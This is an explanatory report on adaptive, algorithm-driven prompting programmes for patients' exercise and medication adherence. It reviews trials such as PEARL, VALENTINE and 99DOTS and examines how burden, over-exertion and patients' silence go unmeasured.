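# AI-personalised nudging in health adherence programmes: risks to patients' safety and autonomy

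## How an adaptive adherence programme works

An adaptive adherence programme is software that supports patients between appointments, usually through a phone and a wearable device, and adjusts that support as their behaviour and surroundings change. Researchers have built such programmes for exercise, medication, chronic pain, dental care and diet. In some, clinicians write the rules in advance. Others use a learning algorithm that uses past responses to set when a patient gets a message, and sometimes which message to send or what reward to offer.

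### Adherence and related terms

*Adherence to long-term therapies*, a World Health Organization report (Sabaté, 2003), gives the usual definition of adherence as the extent to which a person's behaviour "corresponds with agreed recommendations from a health care provider". The word "agreed" separates adherence from compliance, which only requires that patients follow instructions. This distinction is easy to lose in practice. Most of the studies that Sabaté reviewed did not make clear whether the patients had agreed to the plan. A step counter has the same limit, because it records that someone walked but not whether she still wants the plan.

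Sabaté put average adherence to long-term treatment in developed countries at 50%. *Medication nonadherence* (Chapman and Chan, 2025) gives more detailed figures. About a fifth of patients never start a prescribed medicine, 30% to 50% of those who start do not take it as prescribed, and in some conditions 80% to 100% stop over a long follow-up. Adherence also varies within one person. In a month-long study of people taking diabetes tablets twice a day, patients missed more evening doses than morning ones. This variation is the main argument for adaptive programmes, because a patient who tends to miss evening doses needs help in the evenings. If adherence were a fixed trait, a clinic could identify the patients who needed help and give them all the same help.

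Programmes try to raise adherence because treatments work badly when patients do not follow them, and the resulting complications are costly. However, the benefit is easy to overstate. Chapman and Chan cite evidence that, compared with people who did not adhere, the odds of dying were 0.56 times as high for people who faithfully took a placebo and 0.55 times as high for people who faithfully took the real medicine. Some of the advantage of adherent patients must therefore come from other things they do, so a programme that gets patients to take more of their pills may not deliver all of it.

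Engagement is the patient's involvement with the programme, such as opening the app, answering its questions or wearing the watch. A patient can tap on every message without exercising, or walk every day after deleting the app. *Adherence and intensity in multimodal lifestyle-based interventions for cognitive decline prevention* (2025), a paper on programmes to prevent cognitive decline, similarly distinguishes taking part in activities from changing one's lifestyle, and notes that most studies had measured only participation.

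A nudge is an attempt to steer behaviour without forbidding options or greatly changing their cost. A typical nudge is a prompt (a single message or notification) that suggests a short walk. An incentive is money, points or another reward tied to what the patient does, and a large one goes beyond a nudge because it changes what the options cost. According to *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025), such external influences may start a behaviour, but people are more likely to keep it up once they have reasons of their own. Every programme also imposes a burden on the patient, meaning the time, attention and effort it requires and the distress it causes.

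### One patient's day

Cardiac rehabilitation is a programme of exercise training and other support for people with heart disease, often after a heart attack, a stent or surgery. It reduces deaths and hospital readmissions, but Golbus, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out that patients often return to sedentary habits once it ends. Their paper, *A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation*, reports the VALENTINE trial, which tested whether a smartwatch, an app and text messages could help patients at two Michigan health systems stay active.

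Ruth is an invented patient, aged 61, who received a stent seven weeks ago. She attends rehabilitation sessions at a clinic and has agreed with her physiotherapist to walk more on the days between. Her programme uses the watch and schedule from VALENTINE. VALENTINE had no learning algorithm, so her programme's algorithm is loosely based on the new version of HeartSteps, a physical-activity app. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed that version for a 36-week trial with 75 participants and describe it in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*.

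When she enrolled, Ruth picked four times of day at which the programme may contact her, the first at 8.30. Her watch has been recording her heart rate and steps since seven, and a heart-rate reading within the last half hour indicates that she is wearing it. The system estimates her state from these records: few steps so far, dry weather, a weekday, one prompt yesterday and a walk soon after it. The algorithm uses that estimate to set the probability of sending a prompt, say 60%, and then decides at random, with that probability, whether to send one. This morning it does, and the system picks a text that suits a dry weekday morning, suggesting a walk to the end of the street. (VALENTINE had a stock of 284 activity texts.) It then counts her steps for the next 60 minutes and records 1,100.

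At 12.30 the watch is on its charger, so the system skips her. Such gaps are common. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients in VALENTINE had a recent heart-rate reading at 75.9% of the scheduled moments.

At 16.00 Ruth has been reading for an hour. The random draw assigns her no prompt, but the system still counts her steps so that it can compare hours with and without a prompt.

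At 19.00 it sends a second prompt, and she takes 40 steps in the following hour. She may have ignored the message, been driving her sister home, or felt tightness in her chest and sensibly sat down, but the step count is the same in all three cases.

The algorithm updates its rule once a week. If Ruth has walked more after morning prompts than on mornings without one, it raises the probability of sending a morning prompt. It may lower the probability of an evening prompt if those have made no difference.

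### The parts of the system

Researchers call this kind of programme a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI). Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2018), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, set out its components and complained that developers had built many such programmes with little evidence or theory behind them. The table shows these components in Ruth's programme and in a smoking example from Zhang, Dziak and colleagues (2025), *Missing data in microrandomized trials*.

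| Part | What it is | Ruth's programme | Smoking programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision point | A moment at which the system chooses what to do | Four times a day, at hours she picked | Every two hours while the person is awake |
| Tailoring variables | The information that the choice depends on | Recent steps, weather, time of day, past responses | Self-reported stress |
| Intervention options | The possible actions, including silence | A walking text or no text | An easy coping strategy, a harder one or no prompt |
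| Decision rule | The link from information to action | A probability that the algorithm revises weekly | If stress is high, prompt; otherwise stay silent |
| Near-term (proximal) outcome | What a prompt should change soon | Steps in the next 60 minutes | Use of a coping strategy in the past hour |
| Long-term (distal) outcome | What the programme is for | Walking capacity after six months | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 |

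A programme need not send a prompt at every decision point, and one that has a decision point every minute must send nothing at almost all of them. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes* (2024), a systematic review, found 11 programmes with a decision point every minute and another 11 with between one and several a day.

The decision rule also has to cover missing information, and designers have handled this differently. MARS, the smoking trial that Zhang and colleagues use as their main example, asked participants whether they felt bad and whether they had cigarettes to hand. If someone did not answer and the trial then assigned an easy strategy, the app used messages meant for people who had answered no to both questions, in effect assuming that the participant was fine. *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support*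 (2025) describes a type 2 diabetes programme that instead sent a text from an older set of messages when a patient did not answer.

Adaptive programmes rely on the hypothesis that improving a near-term outcome, such as steps in the next hour, will improve a long-term one, such as fitness after six months. This may not happen. In VALENTINE, texts increased walking in the following hour early in the programme, but the intervention did not improve walking distance at six months.

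### Needing support and being able to use it

Good timing requires the patient to be both vulnerable and receptive. She is vulnerable when she needs support because a lapse has begun or is likely, and receptive when she is able and willing to take in the support and use it. Ruth is vulnerable after sitting for two hours, but if she is driving, she is not receptive, and a buzz on her wrist could be dangerous. When she has just come back from a long walk and is looking at her phone, she is receptive but doesn't need support.

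A watch can easily detect when someone is still, but receptivity is harder to measure. MARS excluded moments when the participant was driving or had switched on the phone's privacy mode. These rules cover the clearest cases but miss others, such as when someone is in pain, grieving or busy cooking. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* (2025) describes a different approach, which is to ask. In a two-week study with older adults affected by cognitive decline, a chat program first asked a question to establish need, then asked whether the person felt able and willing to do the activity later that day. It made a suggestion only if both conditions held, and in the evening it asked whether the person had followed it. Asking is more considerate than guessing from a step count, but each question interrupts the person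 again.

### From fixed reminders to language-model coaches

The simplest programmes send fixed reminders, such as a text at eight every morning, whatever the patient has been doing. Rule-based tailoring adds if-then statements, such as "if Ruth has taken fewer than 200 steps since noon and it is dry, suggest a walk". Clinicians can read and change these rules. However, *The Last JITAI?* (Haag, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rules multiply quickly with each new tailoring variable, and that nobody yet has good models of how context shapes health behaviour on which to base them.

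A learning algorithm revises its own rule using the responses it records. It needs data before it works well, so its early prompts may be badly timed. Haag and colleagues warn that annoyed patients may abandon the programme before it improves. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by starting each participant's algorithm with data from an earlier trial. Most learning systems still choose from a fixed list of messages that people wrote.

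A language-model coach can write a new message for each occasion and can also take over the decision whether to send one. Haag and colleagues tested GPT-4 on both tasks in June 2023, using three invented cardiac rehabilitation patients in five situations each. Laypeople and health professionals rated its decisions and messages above those of professionals, though no real patient received a message. This flexibility makes oversight harder, because a clinician cannot read the messages before launch, as they could with a set of 284 prewritten texts.

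### Microrandomised trials and contextual bandits

An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person to a group once. In VALENTINE, 223 patients received either the full programme or only a watch and usual care. Such a trial can show whether the whole programme helps, but it provides little evidence about whether the 8.30 text is worth sending.

A microrandomised trial answers that narrower question by randomising the same person again at every decision point. Patients in VALENTINE's programme group had a 25% chance of getting a text at each of four times a day, or about one text a day. Over six months, 108 patients were randomised 70,552 times in total. Because texts were assigned at random, the moments with and without one should be alike on average in weather, mood and everything else, so a difference in steps over the next hour can be attributed to the text. Researchers introduced the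 design in 2015, and Zhang and colleagues count more than 80 published studies that discuss or use it. They describe it as a way to build a better programme, which an ordinary trial should then evaluate.

The probabilities in VALENTINE stayed the same throughout, whereas a contextual bandit changes them as results come in. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts tries each of them, plays the better ones more often, and occasionally returns to the others in case the first impression was wrong. A contextual bandit does this separately for different situations, so it may learn to send prompts more often on dry mornings and less often on wet evenings. The equivalent of the payout is the reward, a number that the designers choose and the algorithm tries to maximise. For Ruth, it is steps in the next hour. Liu and colleagues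 use a more elaborate learning method, but their system also starts at random and then adjusts to results. It sends prompts with a probability of 50% in the first week, and afterwards the probability can vary between 10% and 90%, so sending and not sending a prompt both remain possible.

A bandit algorithm optimises only the immediate reward. If this morning's prompt gets Ruth walking but also makes her a little more likely to mute the app next month, the reward reflects the walk but not the added risk of muting. Designers adjust for this manually, for instance by including the number of recent prompts among the tailoring variables. Even so, *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) observes that recently deployed systems do not explicitly model how the patient's state changes, and treat it as unaffected by earlier prompts. Liu and colleagues try to address this by tracking how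 useful the participant seems to find the prompts, and by having the algorithm weigh a fall in that estimate against the benefit of sending another. Their reward comes from a weekly questionnaire about how being active feels. More commonly, the reward is a short-term behavioural proxy, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) notes that whether raising it improves lasting health is a separate question.

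Different failures arise at different parts of this loop. Errors in interpreting a patient's silence begin with the recorded data and the estimate of the patient's state. Decision points can burden patients by producing too many prompts, or prompts at bad moments, and a poorly chosen reward trains the algorithm to make the wrong choices. The options can include harmful incentives and unsafe machine-written messages. Tailoring variables can threaten autonomy, since data that show when Ruth could use help may also show when she would find it hardest to refuse. The weekly update can change the programme after someone has checked it, leaving patients with an unchecked version.

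## What trials have found about benefit and harm

Randomised trials of prompting programmes have found modest gains in walking or pill-taking, most clearly in the first month or two. Few compared a learning algorithm with a simpler way of choosing messages. Researchers know less about harm, partly because several trial analyses excluded participants who had dropped out.

### Learning algorithms and walking

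The largest test is PEARL, which Google ran through the Fitbit app in 2024. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial enrolled 13,463 American Fitbit users who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and randomly assigned them to four groups for 60 days. One group got no prompts. The other three got one prompt a day from the same stock of messages, in the morning or the afternoon. For the random group, the system chose the message and time at random. In the fixed group, participants said in an initial survey what kept them from being active, and the system sent more messages about those barriers. For the fourth group, a contextual bandit algorithm chose the theme and time that it predicted would add the most steps over the next 24 hours.

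Neither random nor fixed prompts led people to walk significantly more than those who got no prompts. The table shows how the learned prompts compared with each alternative. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of prompts had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Learned prompts compared with | Extra daily steps in month 1 | Extra daily steps in month 2 |
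|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 296 (p = 0.0002) | 210 (p = 0.012) |
| Random prompts | 218 (p = 0.005) | 147 (p = 0.076) |
| Fixed prompts | 238 (p = 0.002) | 135 (p = 0.098) |

By the second month, the learned prompts no longer differed significantly from random or fixed ones. The trial's primary outcome was the change at two months, and none of the four comparisons the researchers had chosen as primary was significant. Those four did not include the comparison of learned prompts with no prompts, so the gain of 210 steps is a secondary result.

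The abstract of the journal version, accepted in August 2026, gives the same gains over the control group. In it, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) conclude that the adaptive approach "outperformed static behavioral rules". That is true of the first month, but in the second month chance could account for the gap between the adaptive approach and random or fixed prompts. The abstract omits these second-month comparisons.

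A gain of 296 steps is about 5% of what participants walked before the trial. The group that got no prompts also gained roughly 400 steps in the first month, perhaps because people who join such a study already intend to walk more. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the algorithm with about 700 steps.

These results come from 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled. To be included, a person needed a recorded baseline below 8,000 steps and at least seven days with 500 steps or more in the month before the trial and in each month of it. Lee and colleagues used the 500-step rule to judge whether someone was wearing the tracker, and they did not estimate missing values. The analysis therefore excluded anyone who tired of the prompts and stopped wearing the tracker, as well as anyone too ill or injured to walk for most of a month. Slightly more of the learned group stayed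 in the analysis (59%) than of the control group (55%). Random assignment makes groups alike only if everyone assigned stays in the comparison. The 296-step result therefore applies to people who kept wearing the device, and the effect on everyone who started could be smaller.

Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, report a larger relative gain among people with both diabetes and symptoms of depression. Their trial, DIAMANTE, recruited from public clinics in San Francisco and through online advertisements, and the analysis covered 168 people over 24 weeks. Everyone received a weekly question about their mood. Two of the three groups also received daily messages about their steps and the benefits of walking, chosen at random for one group and by a learning algorithm (a contextual bandit) for the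 other. Daily steps rose by 19% in the group with algorithm-chosen messages, 1.6% in the group with random messages and 3.9% in the group with only the mood question.

The learned group's 19% rise is less impressive than it looks, partly because that group started lowest, at 3,197 steps a day against 3,698 in the random group and 3,480 in the control group. Adding each group's gain to its starting figure gives about 3,800, 3,760 and 3,620 steps, so the groups finished close together, and part of the learned group's rise may have been an unusually low start returning to normal. The algorithm also sent motivational messages more often, withholding them 9% of the time, against 24% in the random group. The learned group may have walked more because it received more messages, and the trial cannot separate this effect from that of better-chosen messages.

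### Pills and mood

For medication, the evidence on learning algorithms comes from a much smaller trial, REINFORCE, reported in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 60 people with type 2 diabetes electronic pill bottles that recorded when they took their tablets. Of these, 29 also received a daily text that an algorithm assembled from set elements, such as a mention of loved ones, a count of the days they had taken their tablets that week, or a warning about missed doses.

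Over six months, average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without them. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups at the start, the gap grew from 6.6 to 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.7 to 27.1. Because the adjustment doubled the gap, the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model, which is hard to avoid with 60 people. The control group got no messages, so the benefit might have come from receiving a daily text of any kind.

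The Nudge trial was far larger and did compare different kinds of text, but it had no learning algorithm. It enrolled 9,501 patients in three healthcare systems who were late in refilling heart medicines, according to the NIH Collaboratory's *Nudge Pragmatic Trial Finds No Improvement in Adherence to Cardiovascular Medications* (2024), a summary from a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health. Patients received usual care, a plain reminder, a reminder worded with behavioural techniques, or the behavioural reminder plus a chatbot with preset questions about what was getting in the way.

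After 12 months, none of the texts had increased the share of days on which patients had a supply of their medicine. Refills had improved modestly in the first three months, although the researchers examined that period only after the trial ended. Most patients refilled within 30 days of a reminder, and the researchers suggest that the effect then faded. The benefit in REINFORCE was measured over only six months and in a different group of patients, so it is not evidence that a learning algorithm would prevent the same decline.

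*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of StayWell, a 60-day text-message programme, and analyses 1,121 adults in the United States. All participants received a daily message asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. Two of the three groups also received tips drawn from established talking therapies, selected at random for one group and by a learning algorithm designed to raise mood ratings for the other. Depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24% over the whole trial, with no significant difference between the groups. Because every group got messages, the trial cannot show whether the messages caused the improvement or whether people would have improved anyway. The algorithm did better than random tips among participants with milder depression, but the researchers looked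 for this effect only after the main comparison had found no significant difference.

Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who got only the mood question answered it more often (81% of the time) than people in the random group (76%) or the learned group (74%). The daily tip may have made the programme more tiresome. The true gap could be wider, because the analysis excluded the 54 people who had objected most clearly to the messages by texting STOP, on average 17 days in. The researchers also removed 97 people from the learned group because a coding error had stopped them from getting the messages as intended.

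### Heart patients in VALENTINE

VALENTINE is the trial closest to Ruth's situation, and her programme borrows its schedule. Besides the randomised activity texts, patients in the programme group had a 50% chance each evening of getting a message about exercising the next day. They also had an app for setting goals and a weekly email about their activity, and their exercise physiologists received their watch data.

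Atluri and colleagues report that in the first 30 days, an activity text raised the number of steps in the next hour by 17% for patients with a Fitbit and by 10% for those with an Apple Watch, though the Apple Watch result was not quite significant. The effect began to wear off after a month with both devices, according to the University of Michigan's *Physical activity improves early with text messages in patients with heart problems*, and the researchers attribute this to patients getting used to the messages.

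Atluri and colleagues had expected patients to respond better to texts that used their names, as about half the texts did. Over the six months, texts with and without the name had almost identical effects, and the confidence intervals rule out an advantage of more than about 6%. Neither the time of day nor the type of suggestion made a consistent difference. Other forms of tailoring might still help, because the researchers did not record whether patients had read the texts, and they compared tailored texts with no text rather than with generic texts.

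The trial's main measure was how far patients could walk in six minutes. Over six months, the programme group gained 31 metres more than the control group among Apple Watch users but 7 metres less among Fitbit users, and the overall result was not significant. At three months the pattern was reversed, with a 66-metre advantage for Fitbit users and a 9-metre disadvantage for Apple Watch users. There is no obvious reason why the programme would help Fitbit users at three months and Apple Watch users at six. The reversal is more likely due to chance, or to differences in measurement, as the trial measured distance with the watch for one group and with the phone's GPS for the other.

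Golbus and colleagues could not rule out a useful benefit, because only 169 of the 220 patients in the analysis completed the walking test at both the start and the end. For Apple Watch users, the confidence interval ran from a loss of 8 metres to a gain of 70, which includes the 50 metres the researchers had considered clinically important when they planned the trial. The control patients may also have walked more because they wore watches, which would have made the programme look less effective than it was.

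A rough calculation suggests that the early gains also failed to improve fitness because they were too small. Fitbit users in the programme group walked about 7,000 steps a day at the start, or around 440 per waking hour. A 17% increase in one hour is about 75 steps. Patients received about one activity text a day, so even if the effect had lasted, it would have added only about 1% to their daily total.

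VALENTINE admitted only patients at low or moderate risk who were under 75 and had already completed at least two supervised sessions. It excluded anyone who could not exercise safely without supervision, and staff withdrew one patient after randomisation because the exercise team judged home exercise unsafe. These precautions were sensible for a trial, but they mean that its results do not show whether a commercial programme that accepts any heart patient with a phone is safe.

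### What the trials recorded about harm

An independent medical monitor reviewed every serious adverse event in VALENTINE without knowing which group the patient belonged to. (An adverse event is any harm to a participant's health during a trial, whatever the cause.) That is good practice, but the article on the main results gives no count of these events. The only injury it describes is a hip fracture, apparently in the control group, which a note to the recruitment diagram gives as the reason for a missing walking test. The 2025 PEARL paper does not report on adverse events.

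StayWell searched participants' replies for words such as "kill", "die" and "hurt". Of the 20 alerts this produced, 19 were false, set off by words such as "skills" and "San Diego". In the remaining case, a participant had written about dying. The lead researcher checked that the person was safe, and staff sent details of crisis lines. The system could search only what people typed, so it could not detect distress in someone who had stopped replying. The number of cases it missed is unknown.

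Remote exercise programmes for heart patients have a similar gap. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Telerehabilitation With Exercise as the Core Component*, reviewed 13 randomised trials with 958 participants. Like VALENTINE, the programmes encouraged people with cardiovascular disease to exercise away from a clinic, but most did not use an algorithm to guide patients. On average the programmes improved fitness, though the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

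Ten of the 13 trials explicitly reported on adverse events. Nine of those ten reported no serious exercise-related events, but none of the nine described a plan made in advance for finding them. Zhu and colleagues point out that this makes real safety hard to distinguish from poor monitoring. The tenth trial, from New Zealand, recorded 31 serious events in 22 of its 171 participants, and the programme was judged to have contributed in one participant's case, a hospital stay after a cycling accident. Some of the other nine trials probably left out serious events that the investigators had judged unrelated to exercise, since it would be surprising if none of their patients had fallen seriously ill. Readers cannot check those judgements.

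The SCRAM trial shows why the full count of adverse events matters. Maddison, Subedi and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone Cardiac Rehabilitation, Assisted Self-Management (SCRAM) Versus Usual Care*, tested a 24-week programme in Australia. Exercise physiologists supervised patients live through a smartphone for 12 weeks and then telephoned them weekly. The pandemic cut recruitment to 123 of the planned 220 patients, and the programme did not significantly improve fitness. All 22 adverse events were mild or moderate, and the researchers considered only one possibly related to treatment. But 16 occurred in the programme group and 6 in the control group, which was nearly the same size.

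That imbalance may be due to chance, or patients who spoke to a physiologist every week may have had more opportunities to mention a sore knee. The programme may also have caused more minor injuries than the case-by-case judgements suggest. A doctor looking at one strained calf can rarely tell whether it would have happened without the programme, but comparing randomised groups can reveal an excess without anyone having to decide the cause of each event. The comparison is fair only if researchers look equally hard for events in both groups.

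### Why burden, distress and over-exertion go uncounted

PEARL, DIAMANTE and VALENTINE used a phone or wearable to measure their main outcome, and people who find a programme burdensome are likely to stop using the device. PEARL's analysis excluded people who stopped, just as StayWell's excluded those who had texted STOP. Attempts to recover missing data can add to the burden. When a phone in DIAMANTE stopped sending step counts, the system texted its owner every day, and staff telephoned after more than three days. These contacts took up patients' time, which a step count does not measure.

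Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for measuring benefit and harm. Only 28% of the people in PEARL's analysis completed the exit survey. Among respondents who had received no prompts, 49% said they would recommend the prompts to friends or family, so the answers seem to reflect goodwill towards the study as much as experience of the messages. In SCRAM, the 11 patients interviewed from the programme group were generally very satisfied, but only people who had completed the trial were interviewed. Of the 63 patients in the programme group, 42 had recorded too few exercise sessions to count as having followed the programme.

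Distress can go unnoticed even in people who stay in a trial. One message that DIAMANTE sent to people with symptoms of depression read "Yesterday, you did not reach your goal". Such a message may motivate some people, but others may take it as another failure. The algorithm selected messages by their effect on step counts, so a message would have counted as a success even if it made someone feel worse while walking more.

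Over-exertion is even harder to detect in step data, because a patient who keeps walking through chest pain records a good result, while one who sits down records a poor one, like Ruth's 40 steps after her evening prompt. If a patient then spends several weeks in bed, a rule like PEARL's treats the tracker as unworn and removes the patient from the analysis. Adherence data can also hide harm in medication programmes. Some diabetes drugs can push blood sugar too low, and a doctor may have raised the dose without knowing that the patient was skipping tablets. If prompts then lead the patient to take every tablet, their blood sugar could fall dangerously low while the pill bottle records perfect adherence.

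### What a trial would need to detect harm

Before a trial starts, researchers would need to list the harms that its prompts might plausibly cause. For a walking programme, these include falls, chest pain, dizziness, joint injuries, and anxiety or guilt about missed goals. Researchers would then have to ask both groups about these harms in the same way and on the same schedule. SCRAM reported adverse events at 12 and 24 weeks, and over such long intervals patients may forget a minor fall or a day of dizziness. A short monthly phone call would catch more and also reach people who had deleted the app. Researchers should ask those who leave why they left, and keep them in the safety analysis.

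Hospital and death records are useful because they do not depend on a patient wearing a watch or answering a text. The Nudge trial compared emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths between its groups and found no differences. This result is more reassuring about serious harm than anything in the smaller trials, but it applies to refill reminders, not prompts to exercise.

Small trials can also miss rare harms. If none of *n* patients has a particular event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. REINFORCE sent texts to 29 patients, so even if none of them had the event, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. A trial needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious falls from 1% to 2%. Nudge was about that size. PEARL was larger, with more than 3,300 people in each group, but it enrolled Fitbit users aged 22 to 60 rather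 than patients, who would be in more danger from a fall or a strained heart.

Microrandomised trials are a cheaper way to look for immediate harms. Researchers could apply VALENTINE's hour-by-hour comparison to abnormal heart rates, falls detected by the watch or symptoms that patients report with a tap. If these were more common in the hours after a prompt than in hours without one, the prompts would probably be the cause. The method would miss harms that build up slowly, such as overuse injuries or resentment of the messages. To detect those, researchers still need to include a control group that gets no prompts and follow everyone in both groups to the end of the trial.

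## When silence is taken for disengagement

When a patient stops answering prompts or her watch stops sending data, an adaptive programme can keep prompting her, ask a member of staff to call, or stop trying. The right response depends on why she has gone silent, but the record rarely includes the reason, and disengagement is only one of many possible explanations.

### What a gap can mean

Suppose that Ruth, the invented cardiac patient, sends no step data and answers no messages for five days.

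| What may have happened | What would help |
|---|---|
| She has turned notifications off, or never sees them | Another channel, such as a text |
| The watch has a flat battery, or the network is down | A repair, or a few days' patience |
| She shares the phone with her daughter, who has it this week | A better time of day or another number |
| She is in hospital | No prompts until the clinic knows more |
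| A new tablet makes her dizzy, so she has stopped walking | A prompt review by a clinician |
| Her mood is low and everything is an effort | A person who asks how she is |
| She has decided to leave the programme | One question to confirm it, then no more prompts |
| She walks every day and no longer needs the app | Very little |

Practical faults are a common enough cause of silence to matter. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN runs mMitra, a programme that sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, and its health workers telephone some of those who stop listening. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey carried out a year after such calls. Of the 134 people who remembered the call, 28 (21%) said they listened more regularly because the health worker had corrected the delivery date, moved the messages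 to a better time or updated the phone number. Another four replied that they had not asked their wives, so the phone was with the husband rather than the woman the messages were for.

Pregnancy loss can also look like disengagement. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, list it among the reasons interviewers could not complete a later survey of women in mMitra. A woman who has miscarried has good reason to stop listening to weekly messages about pregnancy, and a cheerful call urging her to start listening again would be cruel.

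Faults that affect many people at once are easier to spot than one person's flat battery, which doesn't cause a sudden change across a whole group. While testing the system that decides whom to call, the mMitra researchers noticed that listening suddenly rose or fell across whole groups of women, and traced these changes to events such as network outages. They then removed from the training data any group whose average listening changed by more than 20% within a week.

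### Prompts that patients did not see

ERA-Nudge, a cardiac rehabilitation trial, shows how long it can take to notice that patients are not seeing their prompts. *Patient Engagement in a Virtual Cardiac Rehabilitation Platform* (Gupta, Durfee and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from the trial, which enrolled 447 patients between May 2019 and May 2023 at Denver Health, a safety-net hospital (one that treats many people with little money or insurance). All patients got an app for logging exercise, reading health information and chatting with staff. The researchers randomly assigned patients either to hospital rehabilitation or to a choice between hospital and home. Separately, they randomly assigned half to get prompts once or twice a week encouraging healthy behaviour.

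At first the prompts arrived as app notifications, with a copy in the app's inbox. By July 2021, patients had told staff that they were not seeing the prompts. Neither the staff nor the app's maker could check whether a patient had notifications switched on. The staff kept the notifications and also began texting the same prompts on the same schedule.

The analysis covered 223 patients, all from the groups assigned to prompts. Of these, 74 got only notifications and 149 also got texts. Over 12 weeks, patients who got texts spent an average of 245 minutes in the app, compared with 167 minutes for those who got only notifications. After adjustment for age, sex, language, education and place of rehabilitation, patients who got texts spent 1.8 times as long in the app (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 2.6).

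Texts probably did reach people whom notifications had missed, since patients had complained of that problem. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the researchers compared earlier patients with later ones instead of randomising the two delivery methods. By the time the later patients joined, staff had more experience and the first year of the pandemic was over. The adjusted analysis also did not include employment, although about 30% of the patients with texts were out of work, against 9% of those without, and unemployed patients tended to use the app more. Employment cannot explain the whole gap, though, because employed patients averaged 216 minutes with texts and 162 without.

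Time spent in an app measures engagement, but Gupta and colleagues leave open whether the extra time improved attendance or health. Patients who preferred Spanish also spent longer in the app, either because they were more interested or because they found it harder to use.

ERA-Nudge had no learning algorithm. If it had, for two years the algorithm would have treated unseen prompts as read and ignored, and it might have estimated that prompting those patients had no effect. Staff discovered the fault because patients spoke up, and patients who have also stopped coming to the clinic are the least likely to do that.

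### Why missing data are not random

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after they account for all the recorded data. Health data often fit this description because people who feel ill are less likely to put on a watch or answer a question.

Suppose Ruth walks 4,000 steps on good days and 1,000 on bad days, and has equal numbers of each. Her true average is 2,500. If she wears the watch on 90% of good days and 40% of bad ones, her recorded average is about 3,080. Now suppose her bad days become so bad that she wears the watch on only 10% of them. Her recorded average rises to 3,700, although she is walking no more and feels worse.

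Filling in the gaps does not solve this. Entering zero treats a day when the watch was charging as a day in bed, while entering the patient's usual count hides any real decline. Zhao warns that filling in missing health data can erase the information in the gap or create a course of events that never happened. Leaving out people with too many gaps, as PEARL's analysis did, avoids the guesswork but excludes those most likely to be unwell. No formula can recover the missing values without an assumption that the programme cannot check against the recorded data, so it has to contact some of the silent patients to find out what happened.

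### Silence checked against urine tests

Researchers in India did this for tuberculosis. Treatment takes at least six months, and stopping early raises the risk of relapse, drug resistance and death. With 99DOTS, each dose comes in an envelope that reveals a hidden phone number when the patient takes out the pills. The patient calls the number for free, and the system records a dose. If the patient doesn't call, health workers see a missed dose.

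*Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS* (Thomas, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes unannounced visits to the homes of 597 patients, where researchers tested urine for isoniazid, a standard tuberculosis drug. The tests showed that 88% had taken their medicine recently, but only 66% had called to report a dose. Of the roughly 200 patients who had not called, about 160 were taking their medicine. A health worker would therefore have to contact ten such patients to find two who were not taking it. About four in ten of the patients who were not taking their medicine had called anyway.

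The true proportion of silent patients who needed help may be somewhat higher than two in ten. The urine test can detect a dose from up to two days earlier, so it misses occasional lapses. The 22% of eligible patients who did not enrol or were never at home may also have been less adherent than the rest.

Silence was also a stronger sign of missed medicine in some groups than in others. Among silent patients, 28% of those with HIV were not taking their medicine, compared with 12% of those without HIV. In the later months of treatment, patients called less often, but their pill-taking hardly changed. A rule that treats every gap in calls alike would wrongly count this growing tiredness with phone calls as a failure of treatment.

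Asking patients is not a reliable check either. Health workers can phone a silent patient and enter the dose by hand. *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB* found that median adherence among 462 people in Uganda was 58.4% based on their own calls and 99.4% once staff had confirmed doses. The second figure is probably too high. *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence*, another comparison with urine tests, found that the share of patients who had stopped that the system caught in India fell from 70% to 33% when researchers added the doses staff had entered. Thomas and colleagues suggest that patients may not want to admit missing doses to a health worker.

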